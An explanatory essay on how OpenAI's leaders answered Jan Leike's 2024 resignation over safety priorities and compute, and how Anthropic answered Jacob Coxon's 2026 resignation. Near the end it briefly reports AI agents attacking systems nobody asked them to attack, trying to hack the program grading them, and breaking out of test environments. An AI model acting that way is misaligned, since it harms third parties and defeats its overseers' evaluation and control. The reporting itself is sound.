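# How AI lab leaders publicly answer critical safety resignations: Altman and Brockman's replies to Jan Leike

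## Leike's charges and the two replies

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as head of alignment at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and then wrote publicly that safety there had lost out to products. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied the same day in under fifty words. A day later Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published a second reply of nearly five hundred words. Leike's was a critical resignation, one in which the person publicly says the employer is handling a serious matter badly. Leaders of AI companies have faced more of these since, including Jacob Coxon's and David Robinson's in 2026.

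### The people and the Superalignment team

Leike had spent about three years at OpenAI and was one of its executives. His group had built InstructGPT, an early language model that learned from people's ratings of its answers. From July 2023 he also led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, removed Altman, then took him back within days. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty. On his return, Altman sent staff a message, which OpenAI published. "Greg and I are partners in running this company," he wrote, which helps explain why two people signed the longer reply to Leike. He also listed "Jan" in a leadership team that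 was "clearly ready to run the company without me". The first of his three immediate priorities was research, along with "further investing in our full-stack safety efforts", and the second was products. Six months later Leike said publicly that products had in practice come ahead of safety.

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, which the company said it could not yet do. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by Leike and Sutskever, explains why. Developers at the time aligned models largely by having people judge the models' output. People will not be able to reliably judge the output of a system far more intelligent than they are, so this method should fail just when it matters most. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human researcher, then run it on a very large scale. This meant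 using AI to help people evaluate other AI (known as scalable oversight), searching automatically for bad behaviour and for its causes inside a model, and deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the tests would catch them.

OpenAI gave the project four years. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Leike put the deadline at mid-2027. According to a footnote to the announcement, success required evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. Other teams would continue OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT.

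OpenAI pledged compute, the computing capacity that developers use to train, run and study AI models, because its plan to run automated researchers in bulk needed a lot of it. It worded the pledge in two slightly different ways in the same announcement. Near the top, the company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it promised the same 20% "over the next four years" and gave the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It then called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected "many teams to contribute".

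So under the fuller wording, the compute was for a problem, and the team was the main but not the only group working on it. The amount was a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and would not grow with later purchases. People often retold the pledge as a fifth of all the company's compute, which is a much larger promise. Within days of Leike's exit, Fortune (2024) reported that half a dozen sources said the team never got the compute it expected.

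### The week of 13 May 2024

On Monday 13 May OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a new model that could hold a spoken conversation. On Tuesday OpenAI (2024) announced that Sutskever was leaving and that Jakub Pachocki would replace him as chief scientist. The notice was mostly a warm message from Altman to the staff and did not mention Leike. In a friendly farewell, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

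Leike's announcement followed within hours and read, in full, "I resigned." Hetzner (2024) noted in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* that several other safety researchers had already left that year and that OpenAI had not answered a request for comment. The blogger thezvi counted seven such departures in six months, including Leike's and Sutskever's, in the newsletter post *OpenAI*. For scale, the Superalignment team had numbered about twenty.

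Leike's last day was Thursday 16 May. On Friday he posted a thread on X explaining why he had left, and Altman replied to it publicly. The same day, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded the Superalignment team and was moving its members to other research groups, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The company told reporters that this change had begun "weeks ago", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), so by OpenAI's account the reorganisation was under way before either of the team's leaders announced his exit. Around the same time, news broke that OpenAI's exit contracts tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to criticise the company. Altman later apologised for the contracts.

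The longer reply appeared on Saturday morning, 18 May, from Brockman's account.

### What Leike wrote

Leike began his thread by listing his team's achievements, praising his colleagues, and calling his departure one of the hardest things he had ever done. He wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world for research on controlling AI much smarter than people.

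Leike wrote that he left because his long-running disagreement with "OpenAI leadership" over the company's "core priorities" had reached "a breaking point". He did not say when the dispute began, what the leadership's position was, or what the breaking point was. thezvi cites a Bloomberg report that the breaking point was Sutskever's departure.

Leike was clearer about what he wanted. He wrote that "much more of our bandwidth" should go to getting ready for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (how well a model holds up when someone tries to make it misbehave), alignment of present and future systems, confidentiality and societal impact. Only one of these was the Superalignment team's own subject. His complaint therefore covers much more than his own team's budget, and someone who thought superintelligence was a distant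 fantasy could still agree with most of it.

After the list, Leike wrote that these problems are hard to get right and added, "I am concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there." This charge is separate from the one about effort, since a company could work hard on the problems and still not be on track to solve them. It is also the most hedged sentence in the thread, because it expresses concern without claiming that failure is certain.

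Leike's next charge concerned compute. "Over the past few months my team has been sailing against the wind," he wrote, and "sometimes we were struggling for compute", so that the research had become "harder and harder" to get done. He worded this mildly, writing "sometimes", and did not mention the 20% pledge. Many readers read the pledge into his words; thezvi, for example, summarised Leike as saying that OpenAI had dishonoured its public compute commitments. Leike did not write that, though it may be a fair inference from the thread and the press reports together.

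Leike reminded readers that building smarter-than-human machines is "an inherently dangerous endeavor" and that OpenAI carries a responsibility on behalf of everyone. He then made the charge that reached the headlines. For years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint about compute had covered only months, so here he was describing something that began before the Superalignment team existed or not long after. He named no product, but GPT-4o, then four days old, was an obvious candidate.

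Leike closed by saying that OpenAI was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI" and "must become a safety-first AGI company". He addressed his last lines to OpenAI's employees rather than the people he had been arguing with. He asked the employees to act with the gravity their work called for and told them he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed.

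Leike's thread refers to "OpenAI leadership" but does not name Altman or Brockman. He described no specific incident, such as a launch that went ahead over an objection or a safety test that staff cut short, and gave no figures for compute or headcount. He also did not mention the attempt to remove Altman, the exit contracts or the end of his own team. An outsider could have confirmed or refuted little of what he wrote from the thread alone. Altman and Brockman, who were about to reply, were best placed to fill in the details.

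### The short post

Altman's reply of 17 May, in his usual lower case, has five parts.

Altman began by saying he was "super appreciative" of Leike's contributions to OpenAI's "alignment research and safety culture". Leike had just said that safety culture came second to products. Altman credited him with helping to build that culture but did not comment on its condition. He then said he was "very sad to see him leave".

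Altman then conceded, "he's right we have a lot more to do". Leike had not used that phrase. The closest thing in his thread is the call for much more of the company's bandwidth. Altman's words could mean that he accepted that charge, or that the company had the right priorities but still had a long way to go. He did not indicate which he meant, and he did not say that Leike was right about priorities, compute or products.

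Altman then wrote "we are committed to doing it", where "it" refers to the "lot more" in the previous clause, but he gave no amount, task or date. He ended by promising "a longer post in the next couple of days", the only part of the short post with a deadline, and he met it early.

### The joint statement

The longer reply, signed "Sam and Greg", also opens with thanks. Its first lines, from Brockman in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, say the two were grateful to Leike and knew he would "continue to contribute to the mission from outside". Leike later did so from Anthropic, a competitor. Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted to explain "how we think about our overall strategy" in light of "the questions his departure has raised". This wording presents Leike's charges as questions and attributes them to his departure.

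Three numbered points come next, mostly about what OpenAI had already done:

- It had raised awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI. Altman and Brockman mentioned demonstrations of what larger models could do, early calls for international governance, and help in pioneering "the science of assessing AI systems for catastrophic risks".
- It had been laying the foundations for releasing more capable systems safely. Their example was GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023. They cited "a great deal of work" before its release, and improvements since then in the model's behaviour and in the monitoring of abuse.
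- The future would be "harder than the past", so safety work had to keep rising "to match the stakes of each new model". Here they pointed to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written procedure for rating dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards a model needs, which the company had adopted the year before.

The GPT-4 example belongs to the safety of current products, which OpenAI's 2023 announcement had kept separate from the Superalignment team's job.

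In the second half of the statement, Altman and Brockman said they expected users to move from typing to a single model towards using systems, now called agents, that combine several models with tools and "can take actions on their behalf". They thought it was possible to deliver such systems safely, but only after "an enormous amount of foundational work". That work included taking care over what the systems are connected to during training and addressing "hard problems such as scalable oversight". Scalable oversight was one of the Superalignment team's central research topics, and this is the closest the statement comes to mentioning the team.

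They then wrote the sentence that newspapers quoted. They did not yet know when OpenAI would reach its "safety bar for releases", and they added that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* presented this as the rebuttal to the criticism that OpenAI was rushing products to market. It is the only place in either reply where they discuss safety and the release schedule together and say which should take priority. They did not say what the safety bar was or who would decide that a model had met it.

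The closing paragraphs are more general. Altman and Brockman wrote that because nobody can foresee every scenario, OpenAI needs to test its models rigorously, think carefully at each stage and keep a "very tight feedback loop". The list ends with "world-class security, and harmony of safety and capabilities". Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* misquoted that last phrase in its summary as a harmony "of safety capabilities", which loses the distinction between the two. Capabilities are what make a model powerful, and Leike had complained that the pursuit of them, in the form of products, was taking priority over safety. Altman and Brockman wrote of keeping the two in harmony, whereas Leike had asked for safety to come first.

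They also promised continued safety research "targeting different timescales" and continued cooperation with governments. They wrote that there is "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI and that "empirical understanding" can help. Neowin took this to mean that OpenAI prefers to learn about safety from real products as it builds them, rather than by planning for a hypothetical superintelligence. In the last sentence, they said they believe in both "delivering on the tremendous upside and working to mitigate the serious risks", and that they "carefully weigh feedback" on their actions.

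The statement does not contain the words "compute", "Superalignment", "priorities" or "products". It also does not mention Sutskever or the team that OpenAI had confirmed disbanding the day before.

### The charges beside the answers

The table lists Leike's charges in the order he made them. The standard for an answer is generous, so the nearest relevant words count even where Altman and Brockman did not refer to the charge. "No answer" means that nothing in the replies relates to the charge.

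| Leike's charge | The short post (17 May) | The joint statement (18 May) |
|---|---|---|
| A long disagreement with leadership over core priorities | No answer | No answer |
| Too little effort on preparing for the next models | "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it" | "We need to keep elevating our safety work"; the Preparedness Framework; "world-class security" |
| Not on course to solve these problems | No answer | Safe delivery will "be possible" but needs "an enormous amount of foundational work"; "no proven playbook" |
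| A team sometimes short of compute | No answer | No answer |
| Safety culture and processes second to products | No answer, beyond thanks for Leike's contributions to "safety culture" | "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines"; "harmony of safety and capabilities" |

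## Whether the replies had substance, and what OpenAI did next

### How critics and defenders read them

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked Altman's short post. He called it "about the most graceful thing he could have said", provided Altman followed through, and thought it reasonable for Altman to ask for a few days to prepare a longer answer. The joint statement disappointed him. His first reaction was that he could not see how it contained new information or addressed the concerns people had raised.

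Mowshowitz tested only one of those two complaints, the one about new information. He asked GPT-4o which items in the statement were not yet known when its training data ended, and it listed some. He then gave it earlier public information, had it look up the GPT-4o announcements on the web, and asked again about each item. By the end, none of them counted as new.

This is weak evidence. Chatbots have a patchy grasp of what was public at a given date, and they tend to give way when a user keeps pressing, which is roughly what Mowshowitz did. He also didn't try the same questions on a statement that definitely contained news, so it's hard to know whether the chatbots would still have called any statement new after that questioning. And a reply can have substance without containing news. If OpenAI had been giving Leike's team its promised compute all along, Altman could have answered that charge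 by saying so, even if the fact was already known. Mowshowitz was probably right about the statement, but the better reason to think so is that neither reply addresses the long disagreement over priorities or the shortage of compute.

Timothy Lee, a journalist, asked more useful questions. Lee does not worry about existential risk from AI and wrote that he had never understood what the Superalignment team was doing, but he wanted to hear from Altman, who professed to be worried. He asked whether Altman had decided that AI wasn't dangerous, or still thought it was but believed that the team had the wrong approach or bad management. He also asked whether Altman, if he was still worried, would put the team's resources into some new effort. Almost any answer could have helped Altman defend closing the team. He and Brockman came closest to answering when they promised to keep doing safety research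 on "different timescales", which suggests some continuing worry but doesn't answer the other questions.

The replies can still reasonably be defended. Altman conceded a point to someone who had just embarrassed him in public, and neither he nor Brockman questioned Leike's motives or competence. Palazzolo wrote in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Altman "didn't take the bait", though she also called him "ever the politician". The sentence accepting later releases also carried a risk, since anyone could quote it against OpenAI after a rushed launch. And a company may be unable to discuss staff or budgets within a day, particularly when the person leaving has given no figures to confirm or correct. That excuse weakens with time, however, and OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about the team's compute in the following days.

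Some observers thought the team's research was misguided, in which case closing the team might have been good for safety. Mowshowitz quotes one commenter, Gallabytes, who called superalignment and weak-to-strong generalization (the team's work on using a less capable model to supervise a more capable one) "terrible frames for how to control neural systems". Gallabytes was happy to see the resources go elsewhere. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the project was premature and compared it to urgent work in 1925 on controlling jet airliners. Mowshowitz thought the approach would help with the next generation of systems, but he did not expect it to work on very advanced ones.

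Altman and Brockman did not make this argument. They listed scalable oversight, one of the team's research topics, among the hard problems that still needed solutions. They did not say publicly that the team had been approaching it the wrong way.

### What happened to the safety teams

Altman wrote "We are committed to doing it" but gave no amount or date, so his commitment can only be tested loosely, by looking at what OpenAI did with its safety staff and compute.

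According to Axios, OpenAI said it was dissolving the team because the work would now be more deeply integrated with its research teams. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024). He had no dedicated team for it. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model have a better chance of changing it, but the obvious drawback is that they no longer have a team to argue for their compute.

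Schulman left for Anthropic in August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment research and was not leaving for lack of support at OpenAI, so his resignation was not a critical one. Still, in under three months OpenAI had lost Sutskever, Leike and Schulman, who had replaced them.

In July OpenAI also moved Aleksander Madry out of a senior safety role and gave his safety duties to a different team, effectively lowering their priority, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported a former researcher's late-August estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left.

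Around the end of 2024, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she described a company growing less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. Leike had made a similar charge, and Campbell was another insider, speaking under oath. Her dates, at least as the paper gives them, are less reliable, because they also put the end of the Superalignment team in late 2024, months after OpenAI had confirmed it. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI. But Musk had claimed that Altman and Brockman abandoned a charitable mission to enrich insiders, so the verdict does not settle whether Campbell was right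 about safety work.

OpenAI also created a mission alignment team in September 2024 to promote its stated aim that AGI should benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later closed the team and moved its seven members elsewhere. Each closure made it harder for outsiders to find the "lot more" that Altman had promised, although companies reorganise for many reasons and can continue a team's work after closing it.

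OpenAI's most definite step was the Safety and Security Committee, which it announced on 28 May 2024, ten days after the joint statement. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, lists its members as four directors: Altman, board chair Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. They had 90 days to review OpenAI's processes and safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI would then publish an update on the recommendations it adopted.

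This commitment was specific enough for an outsider to tell whether OpenAI kept it. It was also awkward, because Altman was helping to review safeguards he was responsible for as chief executive, and the public would hear only about the recommendations that the board accepted. In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it was already training its next frontier model.

The update came in mid-September, about three weeks after the 90 days ran out. Altman left the committee, which became a board oversight body with the power to delay a release over safety concerns. This partly settled who would decide whether a model met the joint statement's "safety bar".

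### The compute pledge

Leike's charge about compute turned out to be his best supported. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, TechCrunch cited a team member who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised 20%.

According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the Fortune report based on half a dozen sources, OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and researchers with new projects could request extra, or "flex", compute between budget meetings. The sources said the team's regular budget never came close to the promised amount and higher-ups routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. The team did publish some research, but one source said the shortage held back its more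 ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. If so, the team may have suffered because of office politics. The sixth said the problem had existed from the outset, in which case OpenAI would have made a public promise that it never budgeted for.

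All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the team, spoke under his own name. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises an interview in which Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI broke the commitment, and that the commitment had been key to recruiting people. OpenAI had fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, so he had a grievance, but his account agrees with the others.

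In April 2026, the New Yorker reported that the team got only about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the investigation.

Whether 1–2% breaks the pledge depends on how one counts, and one of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to count. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. An invented example shows how far apart these are. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute when it made the pledge, and its total then tripled every year:

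| Year | OpenAI's total compute | Team's share at 20 units a year | Team's share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Even on the generous reading, the team would end up with less than 1% of the company's compute although OpenAI had fully kept its promise. Zack Stein-Perlman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, made this point at the time and was confused about why people thought the commitment was big. Lawfare called it "not a trivial commitment" for a company whose largest expense is computing power. In the example, that is true in the first year but much less so by the fourth.

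So a team could struggle for compute, as Leike's did, and still be getting everything OpenAI had promised. The New Yorker's figure of 1–2% comes closer to proving that OpenAI broke its pledge. The team lasted less than a year, and in the first year of the example 1–2% is one or two units, well short of both twenty and five. The figure is consistent only with the reading in which OpenAI provides a very large amount of compute in the fourth year. Under that reading, OpenAI would have to provide most of the compute by mid-2027 to people working on a problem whose dedicated team it closed in 2024.

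Altman and Brockman could have cleared up most of this in one sentence by giving a percentage and the date it referred to, without revealing how much compute OpenAI had.

Altman restated the pledge that summer as at least 20% of compute for safety work across the whole company. This changed the promise, because company-wide safety work can include monitoring ChatGPT for abuse. OpenAI could therefore meet the new pledge without giving any compute to the work the original one covered.

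The New Yorker's reporting suggests that OpenAI's interest in existential safety had faded by 2026. According to Tech Brew, when the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on it, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". After two years, this is about as close as he has come to answering Timothy Lee.

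### The exit contracts

Altman could be specific when he wanted to be. On the afternoon of 18 May, hours after the joint statement appeared, he posted about a different scandal, the contracts OpenAI had been giving departing staff.

Many OpenAI employees received more of their pay in equity than in salary. The papers they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving, or OpenAI would cancel their equity, including equity they had already earned (vested equity). A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, found that OpenAI's version also contained a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred people who signed from criticising the company, even based on public information. They also could not reveal that the agreement existed.

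The practice went back to at least 2019, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. It came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth.

In his post, Altman wrote that the clause on cancelling equity "should never have been something we had in any documents or communication". He took responsibility ("this is on me"), apologised, and said he had not known about the clause but should have. He promised that OpenAI would not take back vested equity from people who refused to sign, and said it had never done so. He also wrote that staff were already correcting the standard paperwork and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him to have it fixed. The post explained what had gone wrong and what Altman would do about it, which is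 more than the joint statement did for any of Leike's charges.

Piper and the former employees she had spoken to still found Altman's offer insufficient. OpenAI had never needed to cancel anyone's equity because the threat had worked. A person close to the company told Piper they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign. The contracts had mostly taken away people's freedom to speak, and Altman's offer left the old promises in force until each person wrote to him. Piper said that many of her sources feared Altman more than the loss of their equity. They wanted OpenAI to release everyone outright and to let them sell at its next tender offer, since these company-run sales were their only way to turn equity into cash. When Piper asked whether OpenAI would sue people who showed her their agreements, a spokesperson answered, "you have our statement. Thanks."

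Within five days OpenAI had given way on most of this. On 22 May Altman and two other executives took questions about the contracts at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI also removed the clause from its exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had also agreed not to criticise them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

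Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024) raises two main objections to the release. It might not be legally binding without a new contract, and OpenAI still controlled who could take part in tender offers, so a critic might keep their equity but never be able to sell it. Still, the release had some effect. Gretchen Krueger, who had resigned on 14 May, was soon able to publish her own criticisms.

Altman's claim of ignorance fared worse, because people could check it against documents. Papers leaked to Vox suggested that he had known, Gizmodo reported. His signature was on the incorporation documents that allowed OpenAI to take back equity, which makes his claim harder to believe, though it doesn't prove he read that provision. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had signed exit papers with the old terms as late as 29 April 2024, according to *OpenAI Fallout*, although OpenAI said it had noticed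 the problem in February.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a court declaration in Musk's lawsuit. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, quotes him as saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on his claim about Altman.

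## How leaders answered Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Leike joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in late May 2024, less than two weeks after he published his thread. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, and it had long presented itself as the more careful company. Jacob Coxon later moved from OpenAI to Anthropic too. He resigned in September 2026, after four months there, and accused both companies.

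### What Coxon wrote

Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He announced his resignation on X on Tuesday 8 September. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry altogether.

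He criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different things. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as adding that many executives choose their words in the press to sound sensible, and that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

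As Stanciuc summarises him, Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not be deciding alone to build such systems. He did not claim that the work was fake. The next day he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

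This makes his charge harder to answer than Leike's. OpenAI could have answered Leike's complaint about compute with a percentage, but no figure would settle whether two companies ought to be racing. Coxon had also not named a particular failure at Anthropic for its leaders to correct. Anthropic's leaders could defend the race or try to change it. His motives were also hard to attack. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too.

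### The first replies

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press story published in Fortune as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the agency's request for comment. Instead, the story quotes an earlier Anthropic statement that the company was taking action to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Leike had asked OpenAI for roughly that rule. But Coxon complained that a company in a race will find it hard to keep such a rule, so repeating it doesn't address his concern.

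Two of his colleagues replied much faster. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to".

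That last admission is very close to Leike's most cautious charge, "I am concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there." Altman and Brockman's closest answer to this was that safe systems would be possible after an enormous amount of work. Hubinger, who leads some of this work, explicitly agreed that his company might not be on track.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also posted a thread in a personal capacity. Nolan quotes him as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said that nobody yet knows how to align these systems reliably, and that current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

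Stanciuc calls Hubinger "a serving executive", which probably overstates his position, since Hubinger leads a research area. Neither Hubinger nor Marks promised anything on Anthropic's behalf. So Coxon got a much clearer concession than Leike had, but from people who could not change the company's plans by themselves.

Hubinger's 10% is also a personal estimate. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of it. Hubinger's figure is more alarming because it covers only the next ten years.

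Other staff seem to have agreed with Coxon. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on messages in an internal Anthropic chat. One employee wrote that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying, and another was glad that he had. The newspaper picked out only a few messages, so they don't show how common the view was.

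### Amodei's essay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on Saturday 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him, neither of them Coxon's resignation. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. This was the recursive self-improvement in Coxon's charge. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6–12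 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown before. He wrote that nobody could have used extra time well in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thought that even an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

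His plan had three steps:

1. Every leading AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its competitors did.
2. AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
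3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that anyone complies.

The first step is a definite promise from someone with the authority to make it. Neither of OpenAI's replies to Leike contained such a promise. The first step also addresses part of Coxon's complaint, since it lets outsiders see whether a company under pressure has started to cut corners. The other two steps depend on people Amodei does not control.

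### Agreeing on the danger but not the remedy

In his essay, Amodei agreed with Coxon that AI was very dangerous and that companies were developing it too fast, but he wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Senator Bernie Sanders drew a different conclusion from Coxon's posts and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

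In a second essay on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause more firmly, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

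In the same essay, Amodei in effect answered Coxon's description of Anthropic. He has long said that the company wants a "race to the top", in which competitors copy one another's good practices. He wrote that Anthropic should prove by its own conduct that a company can act responsibly, so that others follow. He denied that this means hurrying to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes an unsafe one. He conceded that setting an example works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

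This is a better answer than a denial would have been, but it only partly answers Coxon. If authoritarian states must not get there first, someone else must, which is a reason to race. Coxon could accept everything Amodei wrote about good practices and still say that Anthropic was racing to win.

Coxon's objection to private companies making these decisions alone also applies to Amodei's plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown then might have suited it. In Amodei's defence, two of his three steps involve governments, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that he had already set himself apart from the rest of the industry by calling for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced models.

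### Altman's support

Altman publicly backed Amodei's proposal the same day. So did the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*. Altman went further than when he said "we have a lot more to do" about Leike, because he accepted that the pace itself is a problem. But he was responding to a rival chief executive's plan. Coxon's specific charge against OpenAI was that its staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and supporting a slower pace across the industry does not answer that.

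On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a new model on 28 August, Nolan reports. It described the model as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable released model.

### How much the resignation changed

Amodei's essay came soon after Coxon's posts, but earlier events make it doubtful that he was responding to them. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

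Anthropic had responded to its own incidents about a week before Coxon left. It paused some training and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. In a blog post that Fortune (2026) quotes, the company noted that some of its senior leaders had signed the July letter and promised to "say more in the coming weeks" about how it would help with pacing.

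Anthropic had promised something like Amodei's essay before Coxon resigned, so the resignation should not be credited with the plan. Coxon's posts had a hundred million readers, which must have made silence less attractive. They may have led Amodei to publish sooner or to write a bolder essay, but there is no direct evidence of either.

### What Anthropic had done by December

By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei had promised. In his second essay, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He also announced two steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law.

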